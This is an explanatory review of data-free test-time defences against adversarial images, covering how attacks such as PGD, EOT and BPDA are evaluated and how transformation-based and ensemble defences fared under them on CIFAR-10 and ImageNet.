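# Test-time adversarial defence without training data: transformation ensembles and their measured robustness

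## What is a test-time defence without training data, and how is its success measured?

A test-time adversarial defence protects an already trained image classifier, called the base model, from maliciously altered inputs while it is in use. Some defences blur or compress each image before the model sees it, or run the model on several transformed copies and average the answers. Others try to detect and repair suspicious inputs, clean every input with a second network, or adjust a few of the model's settings to suit the incoming images. The best-established protection, adversarial training, instead trains the model on attacked images. This requires the training data and a great deal of computation, and many people who run a classifier have neither.

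### The attacker's problem

An image classifier takes an image *x*, which is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so *x* has 3,072 entries.

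An adversarial perturbation *δ* is a small change to those entries, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. The budget *ε* limits how much each entry can change. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) counts an attack as successful when the top-scoring class of *x* + *δ* differs from the true label *y*, every entry of *δ* stays within the budget, and *x* + *δ* is still a valid image.

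Searching for a changed label directly is awkward, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives no hint of which way to go. Attackers therefore maximise a loss *L*, a smooth quantity that rises as the model loses confidence in the right class:

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all *δ* whose entries lie between −*ε* and *ε*

The standard tool for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It repeats one update:

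*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[ *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each of the 3,072 entries, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, but here the weights are fixed and the pixels change. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step *α*. The projection Π then clips any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range. For example, if a colour value starts at 100, with a step of two levels and a budget of eight, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and four steps in the same direction take it to the limit. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can rerun it from other points.

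To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst perturbation available.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to its usual loss, cross-entropy. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD cannot use it to find an adversarial input. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any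 prediction. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients had vanished for almost every pixel value. When they divided its scores by a constant, the gradients returned and PGD began to succeed. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

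Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. The ideal measure would be true robust accuracy, the share of test images for which *no* perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Nobody can test every perturbation, because each colour value can move up to eight levels either way, which allows up to 17 settings, and an image with 3,072 colour values therefore has up to 17^3,072 possible versions.

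Researchers measure robustness by running an attack and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, but a failed one doesn't show whether the image is safe or the attack was poor. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues stress, and the weaker the attack, the looser the bound. A model that scores 60% under a thorough attack may well be more robust than one that scores 70% under a careless attack.

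Reported robust accuracy can be much too high. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are self-adjusting versions of PGD with different losses, one is another gradient-based attack, and one uses no gradients and only queries the model. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. Some of those papers had tried to follow published guidelines for careful evaluation. Results for adversarial training have held up much better. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 model in 2017, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, now lists it at 44.04%.

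AutoAttack suits fixed, deterministic models, but many test-time defences are neither. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at inference. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that adaptive attacks frequently break such defences and that testing them properly takes more care and resources. The evidence for these methods therefore comes mostly from their inventors' own experiments, and the first thing to check in each experiment is what the attacker knew.

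In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the base model alone, and the experimenter then feeds the result to the defended system. In an adaptive white-box attack, the attacker designs the perturbation against the whole defended system, knowing all its parts and parameters except its future random draws. Two techniques make adaptive attacks possible where plain PGD would fail. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws of a randomised defence. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) computes gradients using a smooth approximation in place of a step that has no useful gradient.

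A defence that Kang and colleagues published in 2021 shows how a careless test can overstate robustness. It passes the features of an adversarially trained model through a layer that solves a differential equation for each input. They reported 57.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 53.69% for the base model. They had run AutoAttack on the defended model and had also tried perturbations computed against the base model. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool its target, and the base model was hard to fool, so most of the images in the second test were clean. Croce, Gowal and colleagues reran that test on 1,000 images, this time maximising the loss on every image. Robust accuracy dropped from 60.9% to 52.2%, with the base model at 53.9%. This removed the reported gain, but it doesn't establish that the extra layer did harm, because a difference of 1.7 points on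 1,000 images is about the size of the sampling error.

That example shows that a perturbation transferred from the base model can do more damage than a white-box attack on the full system. This can happen when the defence masks gradients, because the white-box attack then follows misleading gradients. If a defended model resists the white-box attack better than the transferred one, that is a symptom of masking.

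Some defences mask gradients by design. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that cleans images before classification. Part of its improvement under white-box attack comes from operations that stop gradients from reaching the attacker. Blocking the gradient makes adversarial inputs harder to find by following it but removes none of them, and an attacker who knows about the block can try a substitute gradient.

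### The yardstick: adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses the model's weights to minimise the average loss on images that an attack such as PGD has altered to raise the loss as much as it can within the budget. Other defences are usually compared with it, and the best adversarially trained models now reach about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports the highest robust accuracy, 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% accuracy on clean images. RobustBench did not list that model as of April 2026. Its top entry was a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. An ordinary undefended model scores 94.78%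 on clean images and 0.0% on attacked ones.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure, 75.28%, as the top result. It comes from MeanSparse, an add-on for already trained models, applied here to the 73.71% model of Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, which for MeanSparse is 73.10%, from an attack that used BPDA. The apparent gain of about 1.6 points over the base model became a small loss once the attacker took the add-on into account.

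Most adversarially trained models do far worse than the record. Across the 98 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, Bunzel found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Much of the appeal of test-time defences is that they might provide robustness with little loss of clean accuracy.

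Robust accuracy also has a ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves relating robust accuracy to model size and data, and the curves levelled off near 90%. In a small study, human volunteers also scored around 90% on attacked images, because in about one case in ten the perturbation had changed what the picture seemed to show. A claim of 95% robust accuracy at this budget would therefore be a reason to examine the attack closely before crediting the defence.

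### Why the training data may be missing

*DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) lists the common reasons why training data is unavailable. The images may be private, as with faces and other biometric records. A company may see no advantage in sharing data it paid to collect and label. The dataset may also be too large to send. The paper's examples include Google's JFT-300M image collection and the photographs used to train Facebook's DeepFace model, which stayed in-house while others built on models trained with them.

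In other cases the obstacle is computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten-step PGD makes each iteration of adversarial training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model needed 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, all for pictures 32 pixels wide. Foundation models, large general-purpose models that many users adapt to their own tasks, would need much more. One of them, CLIP, maps images and texts to a shared space and classifies an image by its closest text description. In a comparison in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026), ten steps of PGD with a budget of just 1/255 cut CLIP's accuracy on a set of food photographs from 83.9% to 0.7%. Several groups have adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, but this takes computation that many users lack, and it tends to lower accuracy on clean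 images.

### How free of data is "data-free"?

The term "test-time defence without training data" covers some very different situations. In the strictest, the defender has only the trained model and the single image that has just arrived. Compressing the image, or averaging predictions over shifted copies of it, fits this description. Even these methods can depend on other data, because somebody has to choose settings such as the compression strength. If they choose by checking accuracy on labelled test images, the method has used labels.

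A defender may also learn from the unlabelled test inputs, either one at a time or as a batch. A batch provides more information about what normal images look like, but it also creates a new opportunity for an attacker, who may control one image in the batch or all of them.

Some defences also use public data from an unrelated source. The detector in *DAD* first learns from labelled images of a different dataset and then adapts to unlabelled test inputs. Other methods need a small calibration set of images from the right distribution to set a threshold or a filter strength. Even a small calibration set can be too much, since Nayak and colleagues ruled out earlier statistical detectors for their own problem because tuning them takes training data.

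The loosest case is a defence that relies on a generative model trained on the same distribution as the classifier. Many purification methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images step by step. The defender doesn't use the training images directly, but the generator has learned from them and can produce new, similar images.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how useful such a generator is. They adversarially trained a model on CIFAR-10's training images alone, and it reached 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. The same model reached 73.56% when trained only on images from a diffusion model, and 73.77% with the best mixture of real and generated images. So, for the purposes of robustness, a defender who has a good generator for the training distribution hardly lacks training data. Such a defender may still lack the computing budget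 for adversarial training, which is a good but separate reason to prefer a test-time defence.

Results must therefore be reported with the grade of data access. A purifier built on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model and a defence that only compresses the image may both be called "training-free", but if the purifier scores ten points higher, some or all of the difference may come from what its generator learned from the training set. The base model can also bring in data, as several test-time defences are added to a classifier that has already been adversarially trained with full access to the original images. If a defended system scores 60%, the defence has added one point if the base model scores 59% under an equally strong attack, and sixty points if the base model scores zero.

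## Which image transformations weaken an attack, and does randomising them help?

A defender who has only a trained model and a single incoming image can try changing the image before passing it to the model. An attacker tunes a perturbation pixel by pixel for one network and one position and scale of the image, whereas a photograph of a horse still shows a horse after cropping, blurring or compression. A transformation that disturbs the perturbation but keeps the horse recognisable should therefore restore the right answer. Between 2017 and 2019 several groups built defences on this reasoning and reported large gains, but most of those gains disappeared once other researchers attacked the transformation and the model together.

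### What each transformation removes, and what it costs

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared five transformations on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The simplest is cropping and rescaling. It moves and stretches the perturbation without erasing it, so the perturbation no longer falls on the pixels for which the attacker computed it. The defence cuts 30 random 90×90-pixel squares from each 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the model's predictions. Each crop shows the model only about a sixth of the picture.

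Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to a coarser scale. Guo and colleagues used 3 bits, which leaves eight values, about 36 levels apart on the usual 0–255 scale. If an attacker raises a value by 8 levels, rounding usually cancels the change. But if the values are evenly spread, roughly one in five is close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it, and rounding then increases the change from 8 levels to about 36. An attacker who knows the thresholds can target those pixels.

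JPEG compression rounds spatial frequencies instead of pixel values. It splits the image into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of slow and fast variations, and rounds the fast ones most coarsely, which weakens fine-grained perturbations most. The test used a mild setting, quality 75 out of 100. Low-pass filtering suppresses fast variations more crudely, typically by replacing each pixel with a blend of its neighbours. Median smoothing has a similar effect, but uses the middle value in a small window. These filters also remove useful detail, such as fur or feathers, because they don't separate it from the perturbation.

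Total variation minimisation throws away a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. It searches for the image *z* that minimises

(mismatch between *z* and the input on the kept pixels) + *λ* · (total variation of *z*)

where total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and *λ* sets how strongly the method prefers a smooth result. Small isolated disturbances vanish, and so does some fine texture.

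Image quilting replaces every patch of 5 by 5 pixels with a similar patch from a library of clean images and joins the patches along inconspicuous seams. The attacker then controls none of the pixels that reach the model, but can still influence which patches the method picks. Guo and colleagues filled their library with a million patches from ImageNet's training set, so quilting is not strictly "without training data". It also severely reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on clean images.

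*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) reports how much some of the simpler transformations degrade the performance of pretrained models that were not adjusted to the transformed images. The attacks in the paper's table were not designed with the defence in mind.

| Transformation | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
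|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 2.8% | 94.8% | 2.3% |
| 5 bits per colour | 69.4% | 30.6% | 94.6% | 20.6% |
| 4 bits per colour | 68.0% | 52.1% | 93.1% | 44.8% |
| Median smoothing, 2×2 window | 65.4% | 68.1% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| Median smoothing, 3×3 window | 62.1% | 67.2% | – | – |
| Non-local smoothing (averages similar patches) | 65.4% | 57.1% | 91.2% | 53.0% |

The attacked columns are averages over nine attacks on ImageNet and eleven on CIFAR-10, with 100 images each. Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy because the attacks start from images that the model classifies correctly. Median smoothing was the most effective defence, but it also reduced clean accuracy the most, by four to eight points. Reducing colour to 5 bits barely affected clean accuracy but was a much weaker defence.

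Accuracy differs greatly between attacks, which the averages don't show. With 4-bit colour, the ImageNet model classified 84% of images correctly after one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 5% after the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it tends to leave the image barely across the model's decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back. FGSM takes one step as large as the budget allows, and rounding the colours undoes much less of the damage. High accuracy against minimal perturbations is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who uses the whole budget.

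### Results against an attacker who does not know the transformation

Guo and colleagues used four attacks: FGSM, its iterated version, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, the last two of which look for a minimal perturbation. In their main setting, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights but does not know that the defence transforms the input. This is an odd choice, because the paper faults other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a security system should remain secure even when the adversary knows how it works.

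The results come from several set-ups, and only the first leaves the classifier as it was.

| Model that classifies the transformed image | Model the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | The same ResNet-50 | Cropping: 40–60% correct; total variation and quilting: 30–40% |
| ResNet-50 retrained on transformed images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Quilting stopped 80–90% of attacks |
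| Retrained Inception-v4, with three transformations combined | Ordinary ResNet-50 | About 71% correct |
| Retrained ResNet-50 | The retrained ResNet-50, without the transformation | Up to 50% correct |

The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76% on clean images, and without a transformation the attacks fooled it nearly every time. A gain from almost nothing to 40–60% without changing the model is large. The paper's most striking claim, that its best defence eliminates 90% of strong black-box attacks, depends on retraining with the original images and on an attacker who computes the perturbation against a different network. Neither condition fits a defender who has only a finished model. The retrained models also still lost accuracy on clean images, scoring between 65.4% and 69.7% depending on the transformation.

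Against DeepFool, the cropping defence kept 44.9% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network kept only 1.8%. Against FGSM, the adversarially trained network did better, with 69.2% to cropping's 49.5%, but it had trained only on single-step FGSM examples. The attacker also had full knowledge of that network and didn't know about the cropping, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

An attacker may be able to guess the hidden step. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that, for file scanners, few preprocessing steps are in common use, so attackers can often approximate the right one. It proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before the model processes it. Such a key is harder to guess than a setting like "JPEG at quality 75", which is one of the first things an attacker would try.

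### Random resizing, random noise, and what was left of them

Randomness seems to solve the problem of secrecy, because an attacker who knows the method still can't predict the next random draw. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of networks built for images 299 pixels wide. The first enlarges the image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels. The second pads it with black pixels to a width of 331, placing the picture at random within the frame. The two steps give 12,528 possible combinations, and the networks need no retraining.

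On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the undefended networks classified correctly, the defended networks scored between 97.3% and 99.3%, so the defence reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. DeepFool attacks generated without knowledge of the defence cut the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, to 0%, and the random steps restored it to 98.3%. Against FGSM with a budget of 10/255, the steps raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%, the same pattern as with bit-depth reduction. Xie and colleagues also added the steps to an adversarially trained model and entered it in a 2017 defence competition. The entry came second of 107 teams, scoring 0.924, against 0.773 for the adversarially trained model alone.

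They did consider attackers who knew about the random steps, and let them compute perturbations against a single fixed pattern or a small set of patterns. They ruled out an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible", adding that it might never converge.

Sharad and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a random amount to every colour value before reducing bit depth or smoothing. With random amounts of up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, 4-bit colour's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 52.1% to 67.9%, while clean accuracy, measured on only 200 images, was 61%. Noise alone gave 67.8% under attack and 64% on clean images, so bit-depth reduction added almost no robustness beyond the noise. On CIFAR-10, where median smoothing already did well, smaller amounts of noise raised its accuracy under attack only from 77.3% to 78.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

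None of these experiments tested an adaptive attack over the full range of random draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) did so in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacking cropping and rescaling with EOT, bit-depth reduction and JPEG with BPDA, and total variation minimisation and quilting with both. They reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered, where the strongest defences had kept over 60%. Their attack was also targeted, meaning it had to make the model choose one particular wrong class, and it succeeded every time. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the defender quilts.

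Random resizing and padding did no better. The strongest attack by Xie and colleagues had left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and reduced this to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten random draws. They believed the earlier attack had overfitted to its small set of fixed patterns.

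*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) later showed that these attacks, which the defences' designers had considered impossible, work even without EOT. With a single random draw per PGD step, 200 gradient computations still gave a 100% success rate against random resizing and padding, where the original attack had used 30,000. Against the defence of Guo and colleagues, 1,000 computations gave 99.0%. Each PGD step uses a new random draw, so taking many small steps averages over the randomness anyway.

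In adaptive tests by Sharad and colleagues, all the defences failed, but the noisy ones took more steps to break. Against defences without randomness, the attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to make the model 80% confident in a chosen wrong class. With noise of up to 0.1 added before bit-depth reduction, reaching even 60% took about 45 steps, and with noise of up to 0.2 it took about 140. The attacker also needed a larger perturbation. This added difficulty could hinder someone who must attack in real time or within a very tight budget, but 140 steps is not much work for an attacker who can prepare the image in advance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded more generally that randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason for using it.

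### The Barrage of Random Transforms

One possible reply was that the early defences had been too predictable. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) accepted that each transformation was weak on its own and combined many of them. Their defence, BaRT, draws on 25 transformations, including noise, blurring, colour shifts, JPEG compression and zooming. For each image, it randomly picks up to ten and applies them in random order and at random strengths. They attacked it with PGD, EOT and BPDA and reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work.

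The ratio of 24 comes from NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, in which a ResNet-50 with ten transformations kept 36% accuracy under attack, while an adversarially trained Inception-v3 kept 1.5%. The ratio is so large mainly because the adversarially trained network had almost no robustness. BaRT's clean accuracy fell sharply, from 76% to 65%. It also isn't strictly a test-time defence, because its network has to be fine-tuned on transformed training images to cope with the distortion.

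The BaRT paper checked whether its attack was failing for technical reasons and found that the gradients were neither vanishing nor exploding. But with ten transformations, successive PGD steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, which the paper took as evidence that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations. The steps could also look unrelated because the attacker's estimate of the gradient was very noisy, whether or not a suitable perturbation exists.

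Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the gradient estimates were indeed the problem. The original code and weights weren't public, so they rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. BaRT's inventors had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradients. Each of the network's output pixels depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so it can't imitate a crop that moves parts of the image much further.

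With imitated gradients, the rebuilt BaRT appeared to keep 52.3% accuracy, down from 88.1% on clean images. Accuracy fell to 36.5% when the attack treated the transformations as if they did nothing, and to 25.2% when Sitawarin and colleagues used exact gradients wherever they were available. About half of the apparent robustness in this experiment therefore came from a poor gradient estimate. These numbers aren't comparable with the 36% on the full ImageNet, because this dataset has far fewer classes and the model is a reconstruction.

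Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to give random transformations the best chance. They assembled 33 transformations, used only versions with exact gradients, and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy. Then they improved the attack, mainly by making its gradient estimates less noisy. The table compares the results with two adversarially trained models, one of which was trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The attack budget was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

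| Defence and attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned random transformations, no attack | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Same, AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Same, PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Same, improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |
| Adversarially trained models, under attack | 33.2–37.1% | 45.3–46.9% |

The same defence scores 85%, 71% or 6% on Imagenette, depending on the attack. AutoAttack, the standard choice for fixed models, was the least effective of the three. This is partly because it tends to stop as soon as the model makes one mistake, and a randomised defence may well classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

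The random defence held up better on CIFAR-10. The improved attack lowered accuracy only about four points further than ordinary PGD with EOT, leaving 29.9%, compared with zero for an undefended model. Like all such figures, this is an upper bound, but it isn't obviously an artefact of a weak attack. Adversarial training still gave about 15 points more robust accuracy at nearly the same clean accuracy. Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its robust accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10, still below adversarial training alone, and to only 8.7% on Imagenette.

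### The invariance argument

Gao and colleagues offer a general reason for these failures. A classifier *F* is invariant to a family of random transformations *t* if *F*(*t*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x* and every random draw. The transformations don't protect such a classifier, because they never change its prediction, and an attacker can ignore them and attack the base model. But users want invariance on clean images, because a model whose prediction depends on the random draw is unreliable. Designers therefore fine-tune the model on transformed images or take a majority vote over many draws. Both methods recover accuracy by making the model more invariant, which also restores a stable target for the attacker.

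*Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that although each draw is random, the average of the model's output over all possible draws is a fixed function of the image. A fair test should attack that average, using enough draws to estimate it accurately.

Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off in a deliberately simple setting. Each input is one number. The two classes are bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 and +1, and the best classifier just looks at the sign. An attacker may shift the number by up to *ε*. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance *σ*² before classification. Robustness here means the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Without a defence it is

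Φ(1 − *ε*) / Φ(1)

and with the random shift it becomes

[Ψ(−*ε*) + Ψ(2 − *ε*)] / [Ψ(0) + Ψ(2)]

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Ψ is the same for a normal variable with variance 1 + *σ*². Refitting the classifier to the shifted data moves its threshold from 0 to 1 and changes the share to Ψ(1 − *ε*) / Ψ(1). A majority vote over many draws then averages the noise away and leads back to the undefended classifier. With *ε* = 0.5 and *σ*² = 1, the formulas give these values:

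| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, refitted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Refitted, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

As expected from the argument, the last column rises when the defence is added and falls again as the model regains its accuracy. But ordinary robust accuracy, which counts all inputs, drops from 69.1% to 60.9% when the defence is added. The surviving share rises only because the noisy classifier gets more inputs wrong before any attack, which this measure excludes. In this toy model the same is true for any budget below 1, the distance from the centre of a class to the boundary. Gao and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness of such defences to the errors the defences introduce. An attack success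 rate computed only on correctly classified images can therefore make a defence look better than it is.

They found the same trade-off in real networks on Imagenette, with an attack budget of 8/255. When the defence used up to six of BaRT's transformations, fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When the defence was Gaussian noise, targeted attacks at high noise levels were almost impossible before fine-tuning and much more effective afterwards.

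This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that retraining on transformed images made their defences much better. The results differ because of the attacks used. Guo and colleagues saw the large improvement against perturbations computed on another network, where retraining mostly helped the model recognise quilted or smoothed images. Gao and colleagues attacked the retrained model together with its defence.

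The conclusion that protection disappears entirely requires invariance on every possible image, including attacked ones. Designers usually measure invariance on clean images, where it can differ greatly from invariance on attacked ones. In tests by Xie and colleagues, random resizing and padding changed at most 3% of the clean predictions but reversed nearly all the DeepFool attacks, so the networks were far from invariant near those attacked images. Gao and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that designers of future defences look for randomness that affects only adversarial inputs. The gap did not protect random resizing and padding against an adaptive attacker, who found perturbations that worked for practically all the random patterns at once.

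Fine-tuning also doesn't always remove all the protection. On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues attacked networks that others had trained to cope with strong Gaussian noise. After 1,000 gradient computations per image, their better targeted attack succeeded on only 40.3%, though a targeted attack is harder than causing any error. The 29.9% that remained on CIFAR-10 in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments also came from a network trained on transformed images. Some of this robustness may come from the retraining rather than the random transformations, and these figures don't separate the two. The evidence supports a trade-off between invariance and protection, but it doesn't show that random transformations can never leave any robustness.

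The trade-off is especially awkward for a defender without training data, who cannot fine-tune the model. Strong transformations will then greatly reduce clean accuracy. The transformations that reduce it least are those to which the base model is already closest to invariant, such as small changes of size and position. Guo and colleagues similarly noted that cropping did best at test time partly because they had trained the network on randomly cropped images.

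## How does averaging over transformed copies raise robust accuracy?

Small shifts and mirroring barely change an ordinary classifier's predictions, because most training routines already include shifted and mirrored images. A defender can therefore run the model on several such copies of an image and average the predictions with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The attacker then needs a single perturbation that makes the averaged prediction wrong, which is harder than fooling the model on one view. The added difficulty depends on how similarly the perturbation affects the model's predictions across the copies.

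### Fixed flips and crops

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, studied the simplest transformation ensemble of this kind, TTE for short. It is a wrapper of fewer than 30 lines of code around a finished model:

1. At set-up, choose *K* transformations *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ and never change them again.
2. For each incoming image, make the *K* transformed copies and keep the original as well.
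3. Run the model once on each of the *K* + 1 images.
4. Average the scores for each class and predict the class with the highest average.

As a formula, with *f* for the model's scores:

*F*(*x*) = [ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*t*₁(*x*)) + … + *f*(*t*ₖ(*x*)) ] / (*K* + 1)

The transformations are a horizontal flip, crops and flipped crops. To crop a CIFAR-10 image, the wrapper adds an empty border four pixels wide and cuts a 32×32 window from the enlarged image. This shifts the original image by up to four pixels in each direction, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 possible crops.

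Pérez and colleagues chose these transformations to make the defence easy to attack, so that they could measure it properly. Flips and crops only move pixel values around, so the gradient for each pixel of a copy belongs to a known pixel of the original. For example, a flip moves the leftmost column to the right edge, so the attacker adds the gradient at the right edge of the flipped copy to the gradient at the left edge of the original. Doing this for every copy gives the exact gradient of the averaged score, without EOT or BPDA. The defence also always gives the same output for the same image, so AutoAttack, which suits deterministic models, can attack the wrapper and the base model as one network. The robust accuracies for TTE come from these attacks on the whole system.

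TTE gives up randomness, but this is probably no great loss, since Gao and colleagues broke most random preprocessing defences with ordinary PGD.

### What AutoAttack left of the gain

Pérez and colleagues first tried TTE on ResNet-18, a small standard network, without adversarial training. Such a model has about 0% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, so they used 2/255. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 16.18% to 29.81% and clean accuracy from 92.58% to 93.42%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy rose only from 0.72% to 1.68%. TTE makes an undefended model harder to fool with very small perturbations, but the model remains far from robust.

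They then added TTE to seven published models trained with some form of adversarial training, and attacked them at 8/255. The table lists each model by its usual short name, with its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Base model | Alone | With best ensemble | Gain (points) | Gain from the mirror image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATES | 51.46% | 54.17% | 2.71 | 1.65 |
| TRADES | 53.11% | 55.49% | 2.38 | 1.70 |
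| IN-Pret | 54.92% | 56.43% | 1.51 | 0.35 |
| MART | 56.75% | 58.94% | 2.19 | 1.63 |
| HYDRA | 57.64% | 60.38% | 2.74 | 2.17 |
| AWP | 60.53% | 61.99% | 1.46 | 1.01 |
| Gowal et al. | 63.29% | 64.55% | 1.26 | 1.09 |

The mean gain is 2.04 points, and clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points for every model. The "best ensemble" is the best of 13 combinations of flips and crops, chosen separately for each model using the same kind of test, so the gains are slightly overstated. The last column avoids this problem because there is only one way to mirror an image. The gain there averages about 1.4 points, so most of the benefit comes from a single extra copy. The two most robust models gained the least. Today's best models are about ten points more robust than any in the table, and they may gain even less.

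The reported mean gain for three CIFAR-100 models is 1.29 points. One of the three gains is listed as 1.19, but the accuracies beside it, 28.61% and 29.50%, differ by 0.89. Correcting this lowers the mean to 1.19. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, TTE raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained model from 4.23% to 6.44%. The same model scored 50.20% at that budget under the 30-step PGD attack in its developers' code, so changing the attack shifted the measured accuracy about twenty times as much as adding TTE did.

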